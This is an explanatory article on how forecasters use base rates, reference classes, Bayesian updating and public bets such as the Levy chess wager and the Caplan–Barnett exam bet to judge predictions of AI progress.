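# How forecasters use base rates and public wagers to judge predictions of AI progress

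## What base rates and public wagers are

A base rate is the share of similar past cases in which some event happened. A public wager is a bet between people who disagree about the future, on terms that outsiders can read. To test a prediction about artificial intelligence (AI), forecasters use base rates to see how often similar predictions came true, and wagers to see whether the person making the prediction will risk money on it. People have bet on AI since the field was young, and one early bet, over chess, had most of the features of such a wager.

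### The Levy wager

In August 1968 David Levy, the reigning Scottish chess champion, attended a workshop on machine intelligence in Edinburgh. At a party there he beat John McCarthy, a Stanford professor and leading AI researcher, in a friendly game of chess. McCarthy replied that within ten years a computer program could beat Levy. Levy offered to bet £500 that McCarthy was wrong, and their host, Donald Michie, took half of McCarthy's side of the bet (Levy and Newborn, *The Levy Bet*, 1982). Levy was earning £895 a year at the time. He recalled in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of David Levy* (2006) that he chose the figure arbitrarily and hardly expected McCarthy to accept. A few weeks earlier he had played a chess program and beaten it easily.

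Seymour Papert of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Edward Kozdrowicki, a chess programmer, also joined the bet, for £250 each. Around 1974 Michie doubled his share to £500, which brought the total to £1,250. The deadline was the end of August 1978.

That summer Levy played Chess 4.7, the strongest challenger, in a six-game match at the Canadian National Exhibition in Toronto. He nearly lost the first game but drew it, won the next two, lost the fourth after trying a risky opening, and won the fifth. That put him ahead 3½–1½, so they didn't play the sixth. McCarthy, Michie and Papert paid promptly. Kozdrowicki did not pay, and Levy complained about it in a 1979 letter to a computer chess newsletter. The letter is preserved in the Chessprogramming wiki's *David Levy*.

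Levy then won a second bet, for $1,000 over five years, by beating the program Cray Blitz in 1984. In London in December 1989, he lost all four games to Deep Thought, a machine in Pittsburgh whose moves came in by telephone, according to *ComputerChess History* (1990). He had predicted that score. McCarthy's prediction therefore came true eleven years after the deadline of his bet.

### The parts of a bet

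Any bet on a future event has the same six parts, whether or not the bettors spell them out.

| Part | What it fixes | In the Levy wager |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The event in dispute | A computer program will beat Levy at chess |
| Deadline | The date by which the event must happen | End of August 1978 |
| Odds | How much one side risks for each pound the other side risks | Apparently even |
| Stake | The money at risk | £500, later £1,250 |
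| Criteria | The conditions that decide who wins | A handshake, with nothing on paper |
| Judge | The person who applies the criteria | None |

Levy mentions no special odds in his accounts of the bet, which suggests that each side risked the same sum. A bet at even odds is worth taking for anyone who thinks they are more likely to win than lose. Levy later said he had been absolutely certain, but we can't tell from the bet alone whether he put his chances at 60% or 99%.

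The bet's weakness was its vague criteria. McCarthy had spoken only of a program that could beat Levy, and Chess 4.7 did beat him in game four. No quarrel followed because everyone seems to have understood the bet to cover a whole match. Levy's letter places the Toronto match in August and September, so it also ran past the deadline. If Levy had lost, the two sides could have argued over whether the loss came in time. Forecasters now write such conditions down beforehand and call them resolution criteria.

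Levy did name a judge for a smaller bet. In 1977 he wagered a case of Scotch against a case of vodka with Vladimir Arlazarov, one of the makers of the Soviet chess program Kaissa, on whether a computer could master the ending of rook and pawn against rook. They agreed that Yuri Averbakh, an expert on endings and the president of the Soviet chess federation, would judge the result. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, Levy heard about a year later that he owed the Scotch. In 1975 he had won $100 on much the same question from a different team, which never started work on the problem.

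### Base rates and the two views

At the Edinburgh party, Levy based his forecast on the program he had just beaten, and McCarthy, as Levy saw it, based his on confidence in his own science. Both took what psychologists call the inside view, forecasting from the details of the case at hand without counting past cases. A forecaster who takes the outside view starts with a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the present one to be informative, and looks up the base rate, which is how often the event happened in that set.

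Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner give an example in their book *Superforecasting*, which the economist Bryan Caplan quotes in Econlib's *Outside first* (2015). Somebody describes the Renzetti family in detail and asks whether they own a pet. Before considering those details, Tetlock and Gardner would find out what share of American households own a pet, which is about 62%. American households are the reference class, and the base rate of 62% is the first estimate for the Renzettis. The inside view then adjusts that estimate using details about the family. A large garden and two children asking for a dog might raise it to 75%, while a child with asthma might lower it to 50%. A different reference class, such as households in city apartments, could give a different starting number.

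The terms come from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. *Beware the ‘inside view’* describes how Kahneman stumbled on the distinction in the 1970s, while leading a team that was writing a school textbook on judgment and decision making. After about a year of work, he asked everyone to write down how long the rest would take, and the answers clustered around two years. He then asked the team's curriculum expert, whose own guess had been as hopeful as the others', how similar teams had fared. The expert said that about 40% of them had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. Kahneman's team was, if anything, slightly below average.

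The book took eight more years. Kahneman calls that close match a fluke and does not offer it as proof. His more general argument for the outside view is that people who plan from the details in front of them leave out the divorces, illnesses and bureaucratic problems they cannot foresee one by one, while the record of other teams already includes such troubles.

People disagree about how far forecasters should then move from the base rate. Tetlock and Gardner want forecasters to adjust it for the particulars of each case. Caplan accepts that the very best forecasters gain from doing so, but thinks most people would do better if they stopped following the news and relied on base rates alone.

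### Probability forecasts and calibration

The 62% for the Renzettis is a probability forecast, meaning one stated as a number between 0% and 100%. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) gives a more serious example, the chance that North and South Korea will fight a war that kills more than 1,000 people in the next ten years. A poor forecaster thinks that North Korea is "pretty crazy" and says 90%, while a good one notes that the two countries last fought about fifty years ago, concludes that the chance per decade should not be much above 20%, and adjusts that to about 15%.

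Readers interpret words for probability differently, though many people prefer them to such numbers, which they find falsely exact. According to *Vague verbiage in forecasting*, Andrew and Michael Mauboussin surveyed 1,700 people and found that a "real possibility" could mean anything from about 20% to about 80%. Precision also seems to carry information. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) rounded 888,328 forecasts about world politics into the broad bands that ordinary phrases express, and the forecasts became less accurate.

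When forecasters state numerical probabilities, others can check their calibration, which is how closely those probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance to each of a hundred events, about seventy should happen. A single forecast isn't enough to judge calibration, because events with a 70% chance should fail to happen three times in ten. A forecaster can also be well calibrated while knowing little about individual cases. About 62% of American households own pets, so someone who gives each of a thousand random households a 62% chance of owning one will be very well calibrated but have no idea which households do.

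### Why people who argue about AI use these tools

Much of the argument about AI concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that can do most of the mental work people do. Musser notes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that the term began in technical papers and its meaning has since shifted. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, while Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has said he has no pithy one-sentence definition. Hanna and Bender (2025) quote both in *The Myth of AGI* and argue that the definitions mostly suit the business interests of the people who offer them. Because definitions vary, two people who agree that AGI will arrive in 2027 may be expecting different things.

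The *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends its list of nine predictions for the next twelve months with "AGI 2027" but doesn't define the term, as Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (roughly, "Will the AGI 2027 prediction be graded?"). This is odd because Benaich's report is one of the few that grade their own predictions. It counted two of the previous year's ten as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. Lee contrasts it with LEAP, a survey of experts and successful forecasters by the Forecasting Research Institute, which asked when AI would outdo the top tenth of professionals at 90% of non-physical tasks, for no more than five times what a human costs. The median answer was 2050. Much of the gap between 2027 and 2050 may be real disagreement about the pace of progress, but nobody can tell how much without knowing what Benaich's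 report means by AGI.

People on both sides of the argument can also change definitions after the event. When McCarthy sent Levy his cheque in 1978, he wrote that he did not mind losing. He had expected an intelligent program to win, and the progress since 1968 had come from programs that searched enormous numbers of positions by brute force. The bet was about who would win at chess, though he may well have had a fair point about intelligence.

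Most commentators never have to pay for a wrong prediction. A pundit who writes that AI "could" transform the economy within five years can claim credit if it does, and say it was only a possibility if it doesn't. Tetlock has joked that with this kind of wording he can confidently forecast that aliens may attack the Earth tomorrow. A pundit who writes that AI "may" be about to stall can make the same excuse.

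### The case for betting in public

The best-known defence of public betting came out of the 2012 American presidential election, when the statistician Nate Silver gave Barack Obama a 73.6% chance of re-election and the television host Joe Scarborough called him a joke. Silver offered to bet him $1,000 for charity and later raised the offer to $2,000, as The Week's *Was Nate Silver wrong to offer Joe Scarborough a bet* recounts. The public editor of *The New York Times*, which hosted Silver's blog, thought this improper. The economist Alex Tabarrok answered her in Marginal Revolution's *A Bet is a Tax on Bullshit* (2012), arguing that willingness to bet is a sign of honest belief because a bet costs people who talk nonsense more than it costs people who know something. He added that, at the odds his model implied, Silver should have been content to let a coin decide which candidate he backed.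 In Marginal Revolution's *Bets and Beliefs*, Tabarrok argued that betting also reduces the amount of nonsense, because people who may have to bet think harder before they speak. Caplan turned the idea into a code of conduct in Econlib's *The Bettor’s Oath* (2012). Someone who takes the oath must, when challenged, bet on their words, refine them or take them back. They must state any reservations when they make the bet, and after a loss they must pay promptly and not protest that they were "really right". Caplan's *What’s In the Name?* adds a more practical reason to bet, which is that two people haggling over terms often find out how much they disagree.

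Tyler Cowen, Tabarrok's co-blogger, fears that a duty to bet would become a tax on ideas in general. In *What Does the Betting Norm Tax?*, on Bet On It, Caplan concedes that the norm penalizes thinking out loud, but says the penalty falls on people who do so and then refuse to back down when listeners offer good criticism. One of his readers at Econlib raised a harder problem. Someone who offers to bet on everything will hear mostly from people who know more about the subject, and will lose money even if their opinions are reasonable for an amateur. The oath therefore suits people who only give public opinions on things they know well, which Caplan would presumably count as a benefit.

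### Two-person bets, markets and tournaments

The Levy wager was a bet between named people. In such bets, the parties choose the question, negotiate the terms and risk their reputations as well as their money. Each bet covers one question and depends on the loser's good faith, as Levy found with Kozdrowicki.

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. A contract that pays $1 if some AI system passes a given test by December might trade at 30 cents, which implies a probability of about 30%. A trader who thinks the chance is 40% has a reason to buy, and buying pushes the price up. The price combines the views of everyone who trades, but traders are often anonymous, so outsiders learn little about any one pundit. A commenter on Econlib's *Bets beat the market epistemically* suggested that pundits should trade under their own names to show how strongly they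 believe what they write.

Forecasters in a tournament don't have to bet money. The organisers ask many people for probabilities on the same questions and score the answers once the outcomes are known. The best-known entrant is the Good Judgment Project, Tetlock's team in a tournament sponsored by the American intelligence community. It beat the official control group by 60% in its first year and by 78% in its second, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. It also beat a prediction market of professional analysts with access to classified information, by 25 to 30%. Its most accurate members became known as superforecasters. A survey such as LEAP collects probabilities and dates in much the same way, but forecasts about 2050 can't be scored for many years.

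The same question can move from one of these settings to another. Caplan has open bets on subjects from India's fertility rate to explosive economic growth from AI. The forecasting platform Metaculus has turned them into a series of questions where anyone can enter a probability without betting against him.

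## Choosing past cases to set a base rate

People who agree about history can still get different base rates from it because they count different cases. Caplan ran into this problem in 2023, when he announced a base rate for new technologies, bet $500 based on it, and within three months thought he would probably lose.

### The Caplan–Barnett exam bet

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, Tabarrok assured Caplan that AI already did better at economics than most of their students. Caplan tested this by giving ChatGPT his latest labor economics midterm. It scored 31 out of 100, a D, which Caplan wrote was even worse than he had expected.

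Matthew Barnett, a researcher at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, was surprised that a D could disappoint anyone. In *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, Barnett pointed out that ten years earlier a computer usually couldn't give a coherent answer to an economics question, let alone a correct one. He challenged Caplan to bet on how AI would do on his exams in the years ahead. Caplan, who had won 24 bets in a row, accepted.

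In *AI Bet!*, Caplan explained that he took base rates very seriously, and that the base rate for new technologies "grossly overpromising and underdelivering" was at least 95%. He thought enthusiasm for AI looked more like mass hysteria than a sensible reaction. He didn't list any technologies or give a source for the figure.

Under the terms of the bet, Caplan will give his six most recent midterms to an AI of Barnett's choice by January 30, 2029. The AI gets one attempt at each, and Caplan grades it as he would a student. If it earns an A on at least five of the six (an A- counts), Caplan owes Barnett $500. Otherwise, Barnett owes Caplan $500. Barnett paid his $500 in January 2023, and the terms already account for expected inflation. Because Caplan grades the exams that decide his own bet, Barnett can appeal to Tabarrok, or to another economist both men accept, who may replace an unfair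 exam with the next most recent one. If more than four exams are thrown out, the bet is cancelled and Barnett gets his money back. If either man dies or becomes incapacitated and can't carry out the terms, Caplan's heirs keep the $500.

OpenAI released its next model, GPT-4, in March 2023, and one of Caplan's readers, Collin Gray, gave it the same midterm. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan scored it 73 out of 100, which would have been the fourth-highest score in the class. Barnett had run the exam separately and gave GPT-4 66, trying to mark as strictly as Caplan. Both scores were As, since the cutoff was 60. The two runs differed more than the totals suggest. On a question about credit markets and education, GPT-4 answered "true" in Barnett's run and got ten points from him, but answered "false" in Gray's run and got four from Caplan.

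Caplan wrote that "base rates have clearly failed me". He would not have been surprised by a C that year, a B in three years, or an even mix of A's and B's by 2029. He first suspected that GPT-4 had trained on his blog post, which included the answers, but friends told him it had no new training data. He didn't concede the bet, because he thought he still had a 10–15% chance of winning through luck. Soon afterwards he gave GPT-4 a midterm from a course he had never taught before. It scored 74 out of 90, the highest mark in the class, and Caplan called it "the real deal" in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*.

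Caplan's remarks about the first A let us estimate what he believed before and after it. Suppose the AI has the same chance *p* of an A on each exam, and that the six results are independent. Its chance of at least five A's is then *p*⁶ + 6*p*⁵(1 − *p*). An even mix of A's and B's means that *p* is 50%, which gives Barnett only an 11% chance of winning. If Caplan really expected that mix in January 2023, he had good reason to accept even odds, but he described it only after seeing GPT-4's result. For his own chance of winning to fall to 10–15%, *p* has to rise to about 90%. Barnett's chance in the first calculation was probably somewhat better than 11%, because the results would not be fully independent. One AI would sit all six exams and one professor would mark them, so the grades would tend to be good or bad together.

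### Where the bet stands

Neither man appears to have announced a settlement or a concession, and the deadline is more than two years away. Forecasters on Manifold, a site where people trade with play money, gave Caplan a 7% chance of winning. That figure comes from a listing on the page *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, and the listing seems to date from before March 2025. In April 2026, Caplan wrote in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* that AI had moved faster than most people expected, but he didn't mention the exams.

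In a similar test since then, described in *Is AI's Law School Exam Performance Plateauing?* (Blair-Stanek and Tobin, 2026), law professors gave eight final exams to GPT-5.5, OpenAI's latest reasoning model at the time, and graded it on the same curve as their students. It got grades in the A range on seven exams and a B+ on the eighth. If an AI had a seven-in-eight chance of an A on each of Caplan's midterms, the formula above would give Barnett an 83% chance of winning, which is close to what Caplan conceded in 2023. However, eight grades are a small sample, and they come from a different subject and different graders.

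Caplan can take a little hope from the same test, because GPT-5.5 did no better than OpenAI's o3 had a year earlier, and did worse by some measures. Blair-Stanek and Tobin think this may be a plateau or noise in a small sample. A plateau would help Caplan win the bet only if it were below the level at which an AI reliably gets A's from him.

Results also depend heavily on who writes the exam. In *ChatGPT has Aced the Test of Understanding in College Economics*, Geerling, Mateer and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT a standard American test of introductory economics. It ranked in the 91st percentile for microeconomics and the 99th for macroeconomics, compared with students who had just finished an introductory course. Yet Caplan gave ChatGPT a D, and another economist titled his trial of the next model *GPT-4 Fails Economics*. One question in that trial was how many families would leave a town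 if its grocery stores merged into a monopoly. Answering it required working through two markets in turn. Anyone forecasting from exam results in early 2023 would have had to decide which exams to count.

### The reference class problem

Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Any event belongs to many classes of past cases, the classes have different base rates, and no rule determines which class is right. In January 2023 a forecaster could have put Caplan's subject into at least four classes.

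| Past cases | Event | How often it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Hyped new technologies | The technology did roughly what its promoters promised | At most 5%, by Caplan's estimate |
| New language models taking a midterm that the last one did badly on | The new model got an A | Once in one try, three months later |
| General-purpose technologies | The technology changed the whole economy in the end | Nearly always, by definition |
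| Twenty-year periods of history | World output quadrupled or halved | Never, in Karnofsky's view |

Caplan used the first class, which has another problem besides the missing count. His 95% was about technologies that fail to live up to their promises, while his bet was about whether AI would do well on economics midterms. If AI companies had promised to end poverty by 2029 and only produced an AI that did very well on exams, they would have fallen far short of their promise, but Barnett would still win the bet. A base rate needs both a set of cases and an event to look for in them, and Caplan's event fit the bet even less well than his cases did.

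It isn't obvious how to count the new technologies that delivered what was promised. A forecaster would have to decide what makes a technology new and which promises to judge it by, since inventors, investors and journalists promise different things. The forecaster would also have to choose when to judge it. Many internet companies of the 1990s went bankrupt, so a person counting in 2001 might have marked the internet as a disappointment. Failed technologies are easy to forget, so a list drawn up from memory would tend to make the success rate look too high, while a list drawn from old press releases would probably make it look too low.

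The second class is much closer to the bet, since it uses the same kind of exam and the same grader, but Caplan had only one score from one model when he made the bet. He got the second only after GPT-4 came out. Forecasters who use a series of scores like this usually extend the trend instead of counting successes. A better class for this bet would have been tests on which a computer had recently scored a D. The base rate would then have been the share of those tests on which some computer reached an A within six years. Caplan and Barnett don't seem to have looked for such a count, and few tests of language models would have been six years old.

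The third class, popular with economists, is "general-purpose technologies", which, like electricity, find uses in almost every industry. In the Hoover Institution's *Hoover Daily Report*, the economist John Cochrane groups AI with the printing press, tractors and the internet, and expects it to spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first while firms reorganise. Economists only give the name to technologies that have already succeeded, so the class is a poor guide to whether AI will succeed, but it is more useful for judging how fast AI will spread. In testimony to the US Senate's banking committee, Rinehart (2026) divides technologies further. Some, such as lightbulbs, raise output as they spread and then stop adding to growth, while others reorganise whole industries or speed up discovery. Forecasters can cite history for either choice, but one who classes AI with lightbulbs will expect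 a much smaller effect than one who classes it with tools of discovery.

Caplan used the last two classes in another bet, with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* compares AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to have their full effect. Karnofsky wins if, in any year up to 2044, world output reaches four times its 2024 level or falls to half of it. Quadrupling over the full twenty years would take average growth of about 7% a year. Karnofsky grants that his side would have lost in every earlier twenty-year period of human history, but he made the bet because he expects something unprecedented.

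A forecaster who can't choose between classes can take a weighted average of their success rates. For example, the forecaster might give 70% of the weight to hyped technologies, with a success rate of 5%, and 30% to tests that computers had nearly passed, with an assumed success rate of 80%. The average is 27.5%, more than five times Caplan's figure, even though most of the weight went to his class. The weights are a matter of judgment, but writing them down lets a critic see how the forecaster got the number. Picking the classes before working out their rates also helps, because people otherwise tend to settle on the class that agrees with them.

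### Counts of past technology forecasts

Researchers have checked large sets of old technology forecasts, though they mostly count predictions instead of technologies. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred technical innovations that they thought very likely before the end of the century. Richard Albright, in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002), had a panel judge the list. Fewer than half of the innovations had arrived on time, but about 80% of those in computing and communications had, which Albright attributed to steady, long-lasting improvement in the underlying components. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) examined a larger and more varied set of forecasts and found that short-term forecasts did better than long-term ones, and that quantitative methods did better than expert opinion.

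Forecasts of human-level AI have a worse record. In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predictions of when it would arrive, going back to the 1950s. Forecasters most often chose a date fifteen to twenty-five years away, whichever decade they were writing in. Experts' dates looked much like those of non-experts and those in predictions that had already failed.

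More recent scorecards cover the current AI boom. In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted very fast progress. Two years later, *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* rated three of the essay's claims as on track, one as wrong and two as too early to call, and left two open. Forecasters also don't always err in the one direction that Caplan's figure would suggest. In *Hurtling through 2026*, a forecaster scored his predictions for 2026 before the year ended and found that he had been too cautious about how long a software task AI could complete.

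None of these authors counted the kind of case Caplan had in mind. Kahn and Wiener chose innovations they considered very likely, and predictions by promoters of a new product presumably fail more often. Albright's result still matters for Caplan's argument because it is an actual count, with a failure rate of about 20% for computing. A forecaster who started from that rate in January 2023 would have been much less confident about betting against a computer program.

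The scores also depend heavily on the grader. The reviewer of Aschenbrenner's essay marked down its claim about leading AI systems staying proprietary after reading it broadly, but admitted that it was still true on a narrow reading. Benaich's annual report has a success rate of 20% if its "partly right" predictions count as misses and 70% if they count as hits. A claim that 95% of technologies disappoint would depend just as much on how the person counting treats those that partly delivered.

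### The rule of always answering "no"

A reader who commented on Caplan's announcement objected that even if Caplan's 95% is correct, base rates would not help anyone trying to spot a breakthrough early. Someone who relied on them would always predict "no", be right at least 95% of the time, and miss every transformative technology until it was too obvious to ignore.

A forecaster who is right less often can still have much better judgment if some mistakes are worse than others. If five of a hundred new technologies will matter, a forecaster who says "no" to all of them gets 95 right. A second forecaster picks ten as promising, including four of the five that matter. She has six false alarms and one miss, so she gets 93 right. But if missing an important technology is ten times as bad as a false alarm, her mistakes add up to 16 units of harm and the first forecaster's add up to 50.

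*The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, makes a similar point, that hit rates in general depend on how hard the questions are. A forecaster who is always right about whether the sun will rise has done nothing impressive, so the post compares forecasters with one another on the same questions. Someone who always says "no" to new technologies is likewise usually right because the questions are easy, and is occasionally badly wrong.

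But the objection applies to a rule that treats 5% as "no". A forecaster who gives a technology a 5% chance still thinks it could succeed. An investor who would get back fifty times her stake on a success should be glad to back it, since on average she would get back two and a half times her stake. But she also needs evidence about each of the hundred technologies to decide which to look at, because the base rate gives all of them the same 5%.

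### Updating from a base rate

The standard way to add evidence is Bayes' rule, which treats the base rate as a starting probability, or prior. The forecaster then asks how much more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. This number is the likelihood ratio. The rule is easiest to use with odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

A 5% prior is odds of 5 to 95. If the evidence is ten times more likely when the claim is true than when it is false, the odds become 50 to 95, and the probability is 50 / (50 + 95), or about 34%. The claim is still more likely false than true, but its probability is too high to dismiss. Evidence only twice as likely when the claim is true would raise the probability from 5% to just under 10%. The evidence would have to be 19 times more likely when the claim is true to reach 50%, and 171 times more likely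 to reach 90%.

Forecasters have to judge the ratio themselves, and they make most of their mistakes here. An impressive demonstration is weak evidence, because many technologies that later disappointed had impressive demonstrations too. Excitement in the press is even weaker evidence if the prior came from a class of *hyped* technologies. Every member of that class had excited the press, so the 5% already accounts for it, and a forecaster who raises the number because everyone is talking about AI counts the same fact twice. A similar problem arises when several pieces of evidence share a source. Caplan learned less from GPT-4's A on a second midterm than from its first A, though the second helped rule out the possibility that the model had memorised the answers.

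GPT-4's first A was unusually strong evidence because the bet was about grades on exams like this one, and Caplan graded it himself even though he stood to lose. If Caplan had given Barnett an 11% chance of winning before the result and an 85–90% chance after, he treated the A as roughly 45 to 75 times likelier in a world where Barnett wins than in one where he loses. That is a large update from one exam, but he had expected a C at best that year. One success is compatible with a 5% base rate, under which one technology in twenty should succeed, so the A doesn't show that base rates failed him. Caplan himself called GPT-4 the exception that proves the rule. His mistake was probably to use a rate for technologies in general instead of one for exams.

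The event in Karnofsky's bet has never happened in his reference class, so its base rate is zero. Under Bayes' rule, a forecaster who starts from zero can't move away from it, because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero. Even seeing world output triple in ten years wouldn't change the estimate. To learn from evidence, a forecaster has to start from a small probability above zero, and the historical record alone doesn't determine how small.

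### How much weight the outside view deserves

Kahneman and Tversky offered an answer to this in *Intuitive Prediction: Biases and Corrective Procedures* (1979). The forecaster finds the average for the reference class, makes an intuitive estimate from the details of the case, and then moves from the average towards the intuitive estimate only as far as such estimates have proved accurate:

final estimate = class average + *r* × (intuitive estimate − class average)

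Here *r* is the correlation between intuitive estimates and outcomes, from 0 if intuition is useless to 1 if it is perfect. Kahneman's textbook team intuitively estimated two years, while similar teams that finished took about eight and a half years on average. If *r* were 0.2, the formula would give 7.2 years. Tetlock's advice to start with the base rate and then adjust is a looser version of the same procedure.

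Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, thinks people apply the outside view far beyond the problems it suits. In *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (2010), he accepts that it works well on problems like Kahneman's textbook, where the new case resembles the old ones about as closely as they resemble each other. He doubts that it works for something with new causes, such as a machine smarter than people. He also complains that people use the phrase "outside view" to end arguments that should continue. Each side chooses a reference class that suits it, claims the outside view supports its position, and stops listening to reasons.

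Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later worked at OpenAI, objected to the term "outside view" in *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021). People had begun to use it for reference classes, but also for extending trends, deferring to experts and distrusting any claim that sounds weird. He argued that Kahneman's and Tetlock's evidence supports the use of reference classes, and that the other methods gain credibility from that evidence by sharing the name. He wanted people to drop the term and say which method they were using. By that standard, Caplan's 95% doesn't count as a reference-class estimate, because it had no list of cases behind it. It was closer to a general distrust of big promises, which may be a sound instinct but isn't supported by Tetlock's results.

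The main reply to Yudkowsky is that nearly everyone believes their own case is different. Kahneman's colleagues could surely have explained why their textbook would go faster than the others. Many people in Armstrong and Sotala's collection had detailed reasons for expecting human-level AI within a generation, and theories about how intelligence works did little to improve their predictions. In terms of the formula, Yudkowsky believes that a careful person who understands the causes can reach a high *r* even on a new kind of problem, while his critics want to see a record of successful forecasts before they accept this. Almost nobody has such a record on dates for human-level AI, but a forecaster can build one on exam scores in a few years, so the details of a case should count for more there.

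As Yudkowsky says, people can also choose reference classes to suit themselves, but they can do the same with details, and an opponent can at least inspect a class easily. Deferring to good forecasters can also lead to error. In a 2017 comment on Econlib, Yudkowsky recalled betting thousands of dollars in 2016 that the Go program AlphaGo would lose its match with the champion Lee Sedol. The superforecasters also favored Lee, and Yudkowsky lost the bet.

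The outside view can support predictions of enormous change as well as cautious ones. In *Economics of the Singularity* (2008), the economist Robin Hanson, who debated the subject with Yudkowsky, took as his past cases the two great accelerations in economic growth, the arrival of farming and the arrival of industry. He calculated that if a third followed the same pattern, the world economy would go from doubling about every fifteen years to doubling within a week to a month. Two cases are very few to build on, but Hanson drew them from the same economic history in which Karnofsky could not find a single twenty-year period that would have won him his bet.

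## Three kinds of status-quo forecast

Caplan bet against Karnofsky that the world economy would keep growing at roughly its usual pace, not that output would stay at its 2024 level. People who predict more of the same can mean three different things, and for AI these often lead to very different numbers.

A no-change forecast is that a quantity will stay at its present level. A trend forecast is that it will keep changing at its recent pace. A constant-rate forecast is that events such as wars or mathematical proofs will keep occurring as often as they have so far.

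*Hurtling through 2026*, which Ajeya Cotra published on the blog Planned Obsolescence in January of that year, contains a set of forecasts for 2026. In one pollster's results at the time, people who were optimistic about AI outnumbered pessimists by 4.4 percentage points. Cotra forecast a lead of 4 points in December, practically no change. She also forecast the length of software task that AI could complete about half the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. The record was just under five hours on this test, which is run by the research group METR. No change would have meant about five hours in December. The trend pointed to almost twenty, and Cotra forecast 24.

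Anyone can work out these defaults in a minute, so they make a good minimum standard for more elaborate forecasts. In a 2022 tournament, simple rules did about as well as individual participants, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

### Working out a constant rate

Suppose an event has the same chance *p* of happening in every period, and it hasn't happened in any of the *n* periods so far. A forecaster who doesn't know *p* has to infer it from this record. The simplest starting point is a uniform prior, which treats every value of *p* between 0 and 1 as equally likely.

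The answer follows from a game in which we draw a random number *p* between 0 and 1, then draw another for each period and count the period as a success if its number is below *p*. Each later number has probability *p* of falling below *p*, so the game matches the problem exactly.

After *n* failures, *p* must be the lowest of the *n* + 1 numbers drawn so far. Before the draw, each number had the same chance of being the lowest, so the probability of this was 1/(*n* + 1). For the failures to last another *m* periods, *p* must be the lowest of *n* + *m* + 1 numbers, which has a probability of 1/(*n* + *m* + 1). Dividing 1/(*n* + *m* + 1) by 1/(*n* + 1) gives the chance that the failures continue, given that they have lasted this long:

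chance of no success in the next *m* periods = (*n* + 1) / (*n* + *m* + 1)

The chance of at least one success is whatever remains:

chance of at least one success = *m* / (*n* + *m* + 1)

For a single period this is 1/(*n* + 2), which mathematicians call Laplace's rule of succession. In the Korean example from Slate Star Codex, the two countries had last fought about fifty years earlier. The general formula gives a 10/61, or 16%, chance of a war in the next ten years, and the good forecaster in that example settled on 15%.

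Failures lower the estimate but never bring it to zero, so the forecaster can still learn from new evidence. After *n* periods without a success, the chance of seeing one within the next *n* + 1 periods is 50%. For example, an event that hasn't happened in fifty years has a 50% chance of happening in the next fifty-one.

The rule is weak at the start of the count. With no failures yet, *n* is zero and the rule gives a 1/2 chance of success in the first period, whatever the event is and whether the period is a month or a year. This hardly matters after a long run of failures, but when the record is short, the forecast comes mostly from the prior.

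### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Issawiki's *Laplace's rule of succession argument for AI timelines* describes the simplest way to apply the rule to AGI, which uses only the fact that researchers have tried for about sixty years and not succeeded. If the count starts in 1956, when AI became a research field, there had been 64 failures by 2020. The rule then gives a 16/81, or about 20%, chance of AGI by 2036. But the same calculation would have given a 50% chance of AGI in the field's first year.

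Tom Davidson replaced that 50% with a number he chose in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), written for Open Philanthropy. He called it the first-trial probability, the chance of success in the first year of serious effort to build AGI. He defined AGI as computer programs that can perform virtually any cognitive task. He chose the number by comparing AGI with other highly ambitious technologies that scientific fields have set out to build. The prior is "semi-informative" because it takes into account how hard such projects tend to be, but not what is known about the state of AI in particular.

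Epoch AI explains the model in a guide to Davidson's work. Each calendar year is a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and a generalised version of Laplace's rule updates the estimate after each failure. If *f* is the first-trial probability, the simplest version is:

chance of success next year after *n* failures = 1 / (1/*f* + *n*)

Setting *f* to 1/2 gives Laplace's rule again. The chance of at least one success over *m* years is *m* / (1/*f* − 1 + *n* + *m*). The table shows the resulting chance of AGI by 2036, as seen from 2020, for several first-trial probabilities and two starting dates.

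| First-trial probability | Count starts in 1956 | Count starts in 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (uniform prior) | 20% | 43% |
| 1 in 100 | 9% | 12% |
| 1 in 300 | 4.2% | 4.8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.5% | 1.5% |

With the uniform prior, moving the start date from 1956 to 2000 more than doubles the estimate. With a first-trial probability of 1 in 300, the change barely matters, because someone who already expects a very hard problem learns little from another 44 failures. In that case, the first-trial probability matters far more than the start date.

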